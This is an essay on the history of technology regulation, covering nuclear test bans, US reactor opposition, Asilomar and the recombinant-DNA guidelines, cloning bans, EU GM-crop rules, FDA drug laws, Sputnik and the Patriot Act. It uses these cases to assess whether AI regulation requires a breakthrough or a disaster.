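Governments took a long time to agree on a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The talks had stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes without sending inspectors. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war, both leaders wanted an agreement. The three governments left underground tests out of the ban and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

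The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crosses the country's borders, and it does not limit how many weapons a country may build. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere afterward. The United States exploded about twice as many bombs after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground. Most of the fallout stopped, and much of the public campaign against nuclear weapons faded with it, even though the arms race continued.

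The treaty could succeed where Baruch had failed because it demanded much less. A government could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the other country, so neither side had to admit inspectors. This partly supports Douthat's argument that strict control needs powerful tools of surveillance, since the three governments banned only the tests they could detect. But the tools were aircraft that collected dust and instruments that picked up distant explosions, which were far less intrusive than watching everybody.

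Controls on the spread of the bomb took even longer. Governments completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima (Ebinger 2016). The treaty came closer to the 1946 plan than anything else that followed the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections, but the five that had already tested them, including those whose weapons had prompted the 1946 plan, kept theirs.

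### Opposition to reactors before the accident

A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. It also gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and making sure it was safe. The first large American nuclear power station started up in 1957, but utilities ordered few reactors until the mid-1960s. Orders then climbed to about 30 in 1967 and, after a lull, to about 40 in 1973.

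Opposition grew during the boom. Baumgartner and Jones measured it in their 1991 article *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*. They sorted the titles of magazine articles on civilian nuclear power by whether they were good or bad news for the industry, and tracked how regulators, Congress and other institutions treated it. Magazine coverage in the 1950s was mostly favourable, but by about 1970 negative titles outnumbered positive ones. A small congressional committee that had protected the industry lost control of the subject as other committees began to hold their own hearings, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

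Critics moved from one institution to another in search of a sympathetic one. Local groups challenged licences at the commission's own hearings. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the commission had to take the environmental effects of reactors seriously, which forced it to rewrite its licensing rules. In 1974 Congress voted to split the commission, moving its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research to a separate energy agency. Critics had long complained that promoters of nuclear power should not police it, though Congress also wanted a stronger research programme after the Arab oil embargo of 1973.

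California went further in June 1976, three years before Three Mile Island, when its legislature banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. Organised opponents had won this moratorium without widespread public fear of nuclear power. The month it passed, California's voters rejected a stricter anti-nuclear measure by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. Most Americans still told pollsters that they wanted more reactors.

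Alarming events did occur in these years. A reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, and in 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which Ebinger describes as hardening opponents who already saw civil nuclear power and nuclear weapons as connected. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* also suggests that nuclear power never fully escaped its military associations. The campaigners had no recent breakthrough to cite, but they could draw on the fear of radiation that Hiroshima and fallout had created.

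### How much did cost and demand matter?

The boom in reactor orders ended well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to fewer than 30 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. Utilities ordered only 13 reactors between 1975 and 1978, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident at Three Mile Island. They argue that the industry already faced serious economic problems, although they accept that safety concerns also turned the public against new plants. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* (Koomey, 2011) gives yearly figures that show the same wave of early cancellations. They also show that no reactor received a construction permit after 1979. Because utilities order reactors before getting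 permits, one would expect a lack of permits in the 1980s even without the accident, given the collapse in orders in the mid-1970s.

Slower growth in demand explains much of that collapse. Americans had been using about 7% more electricity each year, which doubles consumption in a decade, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, the growth rate fell by more than half. Utilities also postponed coal plants, which fear of radiation cannot explain.

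Reactors had also become far more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office later found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their builders' estimates, excluding interest. Interest added a great deal more, because utilities had to borrow for years before they could sell any electricity. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* gives the example of California's Diablo Canyon plant, which took 17 years and cost $5.6 billion.

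Fear and cost partly overlap as explanations for the drop in orders. New safety rules could force builders to change a half-finished reactor, and court challenges added months of interest payments. Poor management and over-ambitious designs also raised costs, as utilities moved quickly to much larger reactors than any yet run. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. The effect of the fall in demand is easier to judge, since the fall came suddenly, affected other kinds of power station, and coincided with the drop in orders. If demand had held up, regulation would probably have made nuclear power more expensive and slower to build but not ended new orders so abruptly.

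### What Three Mile Island added

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from a reactor that had been in service for 12 weeks. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public, but Ebinger calls the accident a watershed because it convinced many Americans that the technology was too complex for the people running it.

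Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They imagine an America on its way to 1,000 reactors by 2000. But utilities had abandoned that path by 1975, and the fleet kept growing after the accident, from about 70 working reactors in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990, as companies finished plants they had already started. The accident may have prevented a later revival in orders, although high costs would also have hindered one.

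Three Mile Island had a clearer effect on safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for several months and then required changes to equipment, control rooms and emergency plans. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter inspections and new training standards for operators between 1979 and 1985, as well as efforts to streamline licensing. The new emergency planning requirements helped to close the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Lanouette reported in 1985 that its owner had completed it after 12 years and $4.2 billion. But the local county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and Shoreham never sold any power commercially. The accident does not explain, however, why utilities had stopped ordering new reactors.

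### From invention to regulation

The delay between a nuclear event and a rule ranged from a few months to a quarter of a century.

| Starting point | Rule | Place on the ladder | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | A state monopoly, stricter than a licence | 1 year |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Worldwide control | Never adopted |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A ban on some tests | 9 years |
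| Hiroshima, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Worldwide limits, with exemptions | 25 years |
| Reactor boom, from about 1965 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975 | Licence | About 10 years |
| Reactor boom, from about 1965 | California's ban, 1976 | Moratorium in one state | About 11 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | New safety and training rules | Stricter licence conditions | Months to 6 years |

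Governments acting alone made rules the fastest. After Three Mile Island, the US government also already had an agency with the legal power to demand changes. Agreements between rivals took the longest, and the delay depended on much more than fear, since each side had to believe that the other would not gain by cheating. The length of a delay also depends partly on the starting date chosen. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but negotiators had been working on it since 1958.

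Deployment did more than invention to provoke organised opposition to civil nuclear power. Physicists ran the first reactor in 1942, and a reactor first produced electricity in 1951. Opposition grew when companies wanted to build large plants near people's homes. Each plant needed a site and a licence, and opponents could object at each licensing hearing. This qualifies Weber's finding that uneventful experience reassures people, because neighbours of a proposed reactor had a chance to stop it before they had any such experience of it.

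Douthat can fairly say that nobody would have proposed international ownership of the world's uranium without Los Alamos. But the history of the atomic bomb cannot show whether a burst of visible progress was necessary, because nobody could have regulated the bomb before someone had thought of it. It does show that a burst may not be enough, even after the bomb has destroyed two cities and its inventors have given a warning. The burst also did not reliably produce the popular fear on which Douthat's argument depends.

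Civil nuclear power gives Thiel better evidence. A strict licensing agency and a state moratorium both came without a new breakthrough and before Three Mile Island, the accident people usually credit for them, and both lasted. But he blames fear for a halt in new American reactors that was due in large part to falling demand, and the fear came partly from the bomb. He also exaggerates the reach of American regulators. France connected around 40 reactors to its grid in the 1980s, after Three Mile Island and while American utilities were ordering none.

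## Can a scientific breakthrough bring restrictions without a disaster?

Three biological techniques are a better test than the atomic bomb of what a technical breakthrough can do by itself. Scientists learned to splice genes easily in the early 1970s and announced the first clone of an adult mammal in 1997, and genetically modified crops reached Europe in the 1990s. As far as anyone knew, none of these had injured a person when governments began to restrict them.

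### A pause called by the scientists themselves

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy them. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning an experiment with a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. The bacterium most laboratories used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the part of the experiment that involved bacteria.

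Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much simpler way to splice genes. When Boyer described it at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues then asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Cohen, who had the biggest lead in the field, both signed. Nobody could enforce the delay, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant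 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work. Berg chose whom to invite, and 16 reporters attended on condition that they published nothing until it ended. An activist group, Science for the People, argued in an open letter that biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Lawyers spent an evening explaining who could sue whom after an accident, which, by Fredrickson's account, made the scientists more eager to reach an agreement of their own. On the last morning they voted to restart most of the work with safeguards, with four or five people opposed. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the agreement as interim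 rules the next day.

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of security, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. These rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They bound only researchers with NIH grants, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

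Public fear did not drive any of this. *Doomsday*, a 1977 Time article, says that newspapers paid little attention to gene splicing before Asilomar and ran scare headlines after it. Outsiders noticed the scientists' alarm rather than the breakthrough itself, so the breakthrough was not yet a burst of progress in Douthat's sense. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy "in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

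### Cambridge and Congress

The public took part in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a secure laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." After two packed hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on such experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended it by three months.

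The council also asked a board of residents for advice. Cambridge Day reports that the members included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and that none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides, and agreed that the work should continue under slightly stricter NIH rules. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and passed the board's proposal instead. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the vote was unanimous, with Vellucci in favour.

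Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would pass a law on recombinant DNA research, and identified its breadth and strictness as the only open questions. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, counts 12 bills in that Congress. Kennedy's would have created a commission to license laboratories, inspect them and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which opposed the bill. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, explained that six of the 11 commissioners would have come from outside biology. Two major bills got through committee, but neither chamber voted on one.

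People who worked on the bills disagreed about why they failed. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, credited scientists' appeals to Congress. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that 277 participants at two research conferences had signed protests that summer. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for a House subcommittee, complained that many of the scientists did not understand administrative law. He also blamed the many amendments about minor procedures. He wrote that everyone involved already agreed that the NIH guidelines should be the national safety standard. But universities wanted a federal law that would stop other towns from doing what Cambridge had done, while environmental groups wanted towns to keep that power.

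The danger also began to look smaller. Experts on infection, whom the molecular biologists had largely failed to consult, thought the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and a workshop in June 1977 supported them. The guidelines already covered most of the research. If an accident had happened that year, one of the bills would probably have passed. Without one, the modest guidelines had removed much of the reason for a stronger law, instead of leading to the escalation Thiel fears.

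The NIH then relaxed its rules in stages. According to Johnson, it issued a looser version in December 1978, cut the rules further in 1980, and in 1981 exempted work with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used. But when two scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, the NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that parts of the Asilomar agreement were still in force. Officials had loosened the rules because the evidence changed, so the restrictions were more durable than the shrinking list of forbidden experiments suggests.

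### Dolly

On 23 February 1997 newspapers reported that Ian Wilmut and his colleagues in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Most biologists had thought this impossible, and anybody could understand the breakthrough. The idea of cloning a person "abruptly seemed more plausible", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*.

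President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission for a report the next day. On 4 March he barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning, in his *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997). The government was not paying for any, and the Minnesota Daily quoted him as saying, "I just wanted to make sure that we keep it that way". He could only ask private researchers to stop. Rules from 1994 already restricted federal spending on embryo research, but Seachrist explains that the new order closed gaps in them, such as their failure to cover embryos created for implantation in a womb.

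The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty protocol against human cloning for signature on 12 January 1998. Nineteen countries signed that day, and it took effect in 2001 for those that had ratified it. Germany did not sign, but its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 had made human cloning a crime more than six years before the news of Dolly. That law counts against the idea that a burst of progress has to come before restrictions. It is a small exception, though, because it banned something nobody could yet do, in a country with a particular horror of eugenics.

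Congress has never banned human cloning by statute, although around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they were against it. Clinton proposed a ban in June 1997. In February 1998 a stricter Republican bill failed in the Senate, where 42 senators voted to end debate and 54 voted against. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never voted on them. Almost nobody in Congress defended cloning a baby, but the two sides disagreed over cloning embryos for medical research, and each preferred no law to the other side's law. Many opponents of abortion wanted to outlaw this research, while many scientists and patients' groups wanted to protect it.

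Limits on spending have been easier to pass. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) describes one that blocked treatments that would alter the genes a child passes on. Congress attached it to a budget that had to pass anyway, and President Barack Obama signed it in December 2015, only months after Chinese scientists reported the first edited human embryos.

### Modified crops in Europe

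The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, regulated genetically modified crops before farmers grew them in any quantity. Scientists made the first modified plants in 1983. A directive of April 1990 required companies to submit a risk assessment and get official approval before releasing a modified organism outdoors or putting one on the market. Denmark had passed its own law in 1986, and European officials worried that differing national rules would split the common market. Campaigners were active in Denmark and Germany, but most Europeans didn't know the directive existed.

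Early products met little resistance. British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified tomatoes in February 1996, and it sold well. On 20 March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Two weeks later the EU approved imports of American soybeans modified to tolerate a weedkiller. They arrived that autumn mixed with ordinary beans and without labels, so shoppers could not avoid them.

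Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the imports, and by 1999 large British supermarket chains were removing modified ingredients from their own brands. The EU approved no new modified crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Governments could do this without a new law because the 1990 directive already required permission before a modified product could be sold. A technical rule that few people had noticed gave a later mass movement the means to stop new products, much as Thiel would predict.

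The freeze ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a type of sweetcorn under stricter labelling laws. A World Trade Organization panel later found that the freeze had caused undue delay. Cultivation never recovered, and since 2015 each EU government has been able to ban the growing of modified crops on its territory. More than half have done so. But in December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for some plants produced by newer gene-editing methods.

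The United States had the same crops as Europe and no more victims, but it regulated the crops mainly under existing laws, and Americans ate the food with little protest. A breakthrough alone is therefore not enough to produce restrictions. The political scientist David Vogel tried to explain the difference in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He argues that the United States was usually stricter than Europe from the 1960s to about 1990, banning most aerosol sprays that damaged the ozone layer, for example, and that Europe then became stricter.

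Vogel gives three reasons for the reversal. European voters demanded more protection after a series of scandals, the worst of which was BSE, while American demand weakened. European leaders became more willing to regulate as the Republican Party turned against new rules. Europe also came to accept the precautionary principle, which allows restrictions while the science is uncertain, whereas American agencies increasingly had to show that a risk was real and worth the cost of reducing.

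On this account, modified food suffered because BSE, a disaster in a different industry, destroyed trust in the officials who vouched for modified soybeans, even though it provided no evidence about the soybeans themselves. The case is therefore awkward for both men. Douthat is right that something alarming came before the strict policy, but it was a food safety failure that didn't result from a technological advance.

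Other scholars doubt that the general reversal was so large. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and colleagues examined 100 risks chosen from a list of nearly 3,000 and found only a slight shift towards greater strictness in Europe. Vogel had concentrated on prominent disputes, where a contrast is easier to find. His explanation of the crop dispute could still be right, but it is weaker support for predicting that Europe will always act first on a new technology, even though it did so with the EU AI Act.

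### Were these restrictions cheap?

A sceptic could reply that these cases are poor guides to AI because governments gave up very little in them. Companies expect enormous profits from AI, and governments expect military power from it.

The objection is strongest for cloning. Clinton didn't halt any existing project, and hardly anyone stood to profit from cloned children. Congress deadlocked over whether to ban research that might lead to treatments.

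Gene splicing is a less clear case. The 1974 pause lasted only seven months, though it set back researchers racing to publish first. There was also a prospect of profit by 1977. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* noted that General Electric already held three patents and that two universities had applied for their own. The rules loosened as the commercial promise grew, as the sceptic would expect, but reassuring evidence about *E. coli* arrived in the same years and would explain much of the loosening by itself. Cambridge is a better test. When the Swiss-based company Biogen announced plans for a plant there in 1980, the council brought back its residents' board to consider rules for manufacturing (McKibben 1980). The city extended its controls to companies the following year and still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The controls survived despite the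 high stakes partly because companies could operate under them.

Military value is harder to dismiss. Most major powers had renounced germ weapons in a 1972 treaty, so American biologists were not giving up an arms programme when they paused. The Soviet Union had also signed the treaty, and it sent scientists to Asilomar. But around the same time, despite the scientists' restraint, it was secretly setting up a large programme to apply genetic engineering to germ weapons, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

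Europe's freeze was expensive, but much of the cost fell on other countries. American officials estimated that their farmers lost about $300 million a year in maize sales. European farmers grew almost no modified crops, so they had little to lose, and supermarkets could find other suppliers. Throughout the freeze, Europe kept importing modified soybeans to feed its pigs and chickens because replacing them would have been expensive. The large sums at stake did not prevent regulation, but they influenced which products governments restricted.

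### Quick rules and broad movements

| Rule | Delay | Who pushed | Was the public mobilised? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | 3 years from the new method | Scientists and officials | Barely | Yes, in a looser form |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Under 4 years | The mayor, residents and dissenting scientists | Yes, locally | Yes, and it grew to cover companies |
| US cloning funds ban, 1997 | 9 days | The president | No, though most people disapproved of cloning | Yes, beside wider limits on embryo research |
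| Council of Europe protocol, 1998 | 11 months | Governments | No | Yes, where ratified |
| EU crop directive, 1990 | 7 years from the first modified plant | Officials and a few governments | In a few countries | Yes, and later laws tightened it |
| EU approval freeze, 1998 | 2 years from the first soybean imports | Campaigners, retailers and governments | Yes | Until 2004 |

The fastest rules came from people who already had the authority to make them. Clinton needed only a memorandum, and the NIH could attach conditions to its own grants. Neither had to win over voters, and their rules covered little beyond publicly funded work. Kennedy's bill would have applied to everyone, which gave opponents a reason to fight it.

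Broad movements formed more slowly, and where ordinary people could intervene, such as at a council hearing or through their choice of supermarket. They did not always want the strictest rule available, and Cambridge is one example.

The biologists' success also depended on the NIH's unusual leverage. The agency paid for the vast majority of gene-splicing research, so it could enforce restrictions by withdrawing funding, without a new law. The National Library of Medicine adds that scientists were already used to taking guidance from NIH committees. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from private investment and sales, so a government that wanted to bind them in the same way would usually need the kind of statute that Congress failed to pass in 1977.

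## What do sudden disasters and security shocks produce?

No accident prompted the gene-splicing bills of 1977, and Congress passed none of them. The history of American drug law shows how an accident can help regulation pass. It also provides a test of one of Thiel's examples, since he cited the FDA as proof that the world had submitted to safety long before AI. Governments have reacted very differently to shocks caused by an enemy.

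### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require American companies to test a new medicine before selling it. The FDA mainly enforced the law by going to court over impure or falsely labelled products already on sale. In the spring of 1933, Rexford Tugwell, an official in Franklin Roosevelt's new administration, set up a group to write a stronger law. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the group's bill that June.

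The bill then spent five years in Congress. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft it and who admits to being a biased judge, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Makers of branded remedies wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising. Apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that their sprays left on fruit. The Senate passed a version in May 1935 and the House passed another in June 1936, but the two chambers could not agree which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, and the House did not act on it for the rest of the year.

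In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug that worked remarkably well against streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, which no law required it to test. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that more than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. FDA staff searched the country for the elixir and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. They could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, and it would have been legal to sell as a "solution".

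Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Carpenter and Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars of regulation commonly say new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the usual account, a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry forces politicians to act.

The 1938 act fits that story only in part. Both chambers had passed a version of the bill before anyone took the elixir, and Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some new law would pass. He also found hardly any public outcry that could explain its passage. Most newspapers ignored the bill, and five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. The bill's opponents also won concessions after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress left the advertising of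 food and drugs with the Federal Trade Commission, as many drug makers wanted. In June the House approved a court-review clause for the apple growers that the agriculture secretary considered worse than no new law, though negotiators from the two chambers then softened it.

The deaths do explain one clause, the most important one for the future of drug regulation. Tugwell's group had deliberately left licensing out of the original bill, and Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted it. After the deaths, Copeland proposed that no company could sell a new drug until the government had found it safe. The Senate agreed without debate, and a similar clause became part of the final act. The disaster therefore moved the law from policing products already on sale to requiring something close to a licence for new drugs.

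It is harder to say how much the deaths sped up the rest. The FDA's historian, John Swann, gives them more credit than Cavers does. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, he says floundering bills finally received serious attention. Cavers watched the bill more closely, but he had reason to stress the years of work by people like himself.

Douthat could point out that progress led to the accident in one sense, since sulfanilamide was itself a medical breakthrough and its success created the demand for a liquid version. But nobody was frightened by the new drug's power. The danger came from an old solvent that medical journals had already reported was toxic.

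### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The next major drug law began as an attempt to make medicines cheaper. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices. A former drug company executive remarked at the hearings that some of the products did not work, which drew more attention than the prices had. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

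Thalidomide, a German sedative, was by then on sale in more than 40 countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined about a month earlier. She refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was too weak. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia separately linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. It had harmed about 8,000 to 10,000 children worldwide. There were about 17 cases in the United States, some from tablets parents had brought home from abroad and the rest from samples Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors for testing.

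The first reports of the danger had little effect on Congress. In the spring of 1962 the heart specialist Helen Taussig, who had seen affected babies in Europe, described it to legislators, and the *New York Times* and the Associated Press carried short reports. In July, after Kefauver's staff gave the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal, the paper put America's near miss on its front page. Congress passed a revised bill unanimously on 2 October, and President John F. Kennedy signed it eight days later.

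A disaster mostly abroad can therefore produce a strict law at home, which gives some support to the hope that a warning shot might be enough to bring about AI regulation. But the facts had been available for months before someone trying to pass a bill turned them into a story about a brave official and a narrow escape.

The main provision of the resulting law did not address what had gone wrong with thalidomide. It required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, but thalidomide did work as a sedative and was unsafe. Kelsey had kept it off the American market with powers Congress granted in 1938, although under that law a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. Other provisions fitted the case better, such as closer supervision of drug trials and a rule that patients must consent to take part. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris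 Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the agency drafted the provisions that Kefauver added after thalidomide. His bill had been inspired by concern over high prices, but *Orphans in the Market* reports that most of its measures against them were dropped. The scandal helped the parts of the bill that people could connect with safety.

Critics argue that Congress learned the wrong lesson. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out that the FDA learned about the birth defects only when the public did, so its reviewers had not foreseen them. That is fair, but Kelsey could see that the safety data were poor without foreseeing the birth defects, and she had asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy before anyone announced the link. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* goes further and calls the 1938 and 1962 rules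 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. If so, more tests on them would have made the drug look safer than it was. These objections concern the quality of the rules and do not change the fact that both sets lasted.

The drug laws partly support Thiel's argument. A strict, durable licensing system developed without a burst of progress that frightened people, and it became stricter over time. But it took two disasters to build, so it is poor evidence that a general fear of technology was enough to produce it.

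### Harm that led to no law

When the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, called for a stronger law after the elixir deaths, he also cited dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug that had gone on sale some years earlier. It had killed or blinded many users, and Campbell said it was still doing so. Congress had passed no law in response.

Few people remember dinitrophenol today, while histories of drug regulation nearly always mention the elixir. This makes disasters seem to lead to laws more reliably than they do. Looking back from a law usually turns up a tragedy, but a fair test would count how many of all tragedies led to laws. Hardly anyone has done that count, because people rarely study disasters that led to no law.

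The two drugs suggest some reasons for the difference. The elixir killed its victims within about two months, many were children, and one company had made all of it. The harm from dinitrophenol was spread over years, which made it a poor focusing event. Part of the difference may also be due to the FDA's role in telling the story, since the agency has its own reasons to remember the disasters that enlarged its powers. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, says he documents how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence.

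### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This was a burst of progress in Douthat's sense, since radio receivers all over the world could pick up its signal. Sputnik harmed nobody, but Americans reasoned that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

Historians disagree about how frightened the public was. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes a panic that politicians and journalists encouraged. It also cites the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who argues that most Americans did not panic and that politicians, the press, the defence industry and scientists hoping for grants created the crisis. NASA's account partly supports him, because it describes a furore that built over several days as commentators worked out what the satellite meant.

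President Dwight Eisenhower thought the alarm was exaggerated. American U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet territory since 1956, and he knew from the pictures that the Soviet Union had not prepared to deploy long-range missiles. He could not reveal this without exposing the flights. A committee he had asked to study fallout shelters recommended raising the planned number of long-range missiles from 80 to 600, and its secret report leaked in December. Under pressure, Eisenhower accepted about $2 billion in extra defence spending that he considered unnecessary.

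The government also reorganised its science. The Defense Department set up a research agency in February 1958, and Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July. NASA opened on 1 October with a budget of about $340 million and about 8,240 staff, 8,000 of whom came from an older aeronautics agency. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September, paid for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Officials had begun planning to support science and mathematics teaching before Sputnik, because they expected Congress to block their earlier proposal to build classrooms.

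After Sputnik, Americans saw a frightening new technology and demanded more of it. Restraint came much later and was much more limited, with governments agreeing in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. This precedent counts against the expectation that visible progress makes people cautious, but it does not refute Douthat, who never said that every burst would create a demand for safety.

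Sputnik better supports Douthat's other premise, that progress supplies the tools of control. Eisenhower was already interested in using satellites to photograph the Soviet Union without sending aircraft into its airspace. Satellite technology had sped up the arms race, but by 1972 spy satellites were good enough for the American and Soviet governments to sign limits on long-range missiles and check each other's compliance.

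### The weeks after 11 September

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people using knives and ordinary airliners, not new technology. The House passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks. The act made it easier for investigators to obtain private records, monitor communications and share intelligence.

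In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller showed that Americans tend to rally behind their president after a sudden and dramatic international event that involves the country directly. Bush's rally was the largest on record, with his Gallup approval rating rising from 51% just before the attacks to 86% just after them. The previous record was his father's 18-point rise at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. By 21–22 September Bush's approval had reached 90%, the highest that Gallup had ever measured, according to Moore's *Bush Job Approval Highest in Gallup History*. Approval of Congress peaked at 84%.

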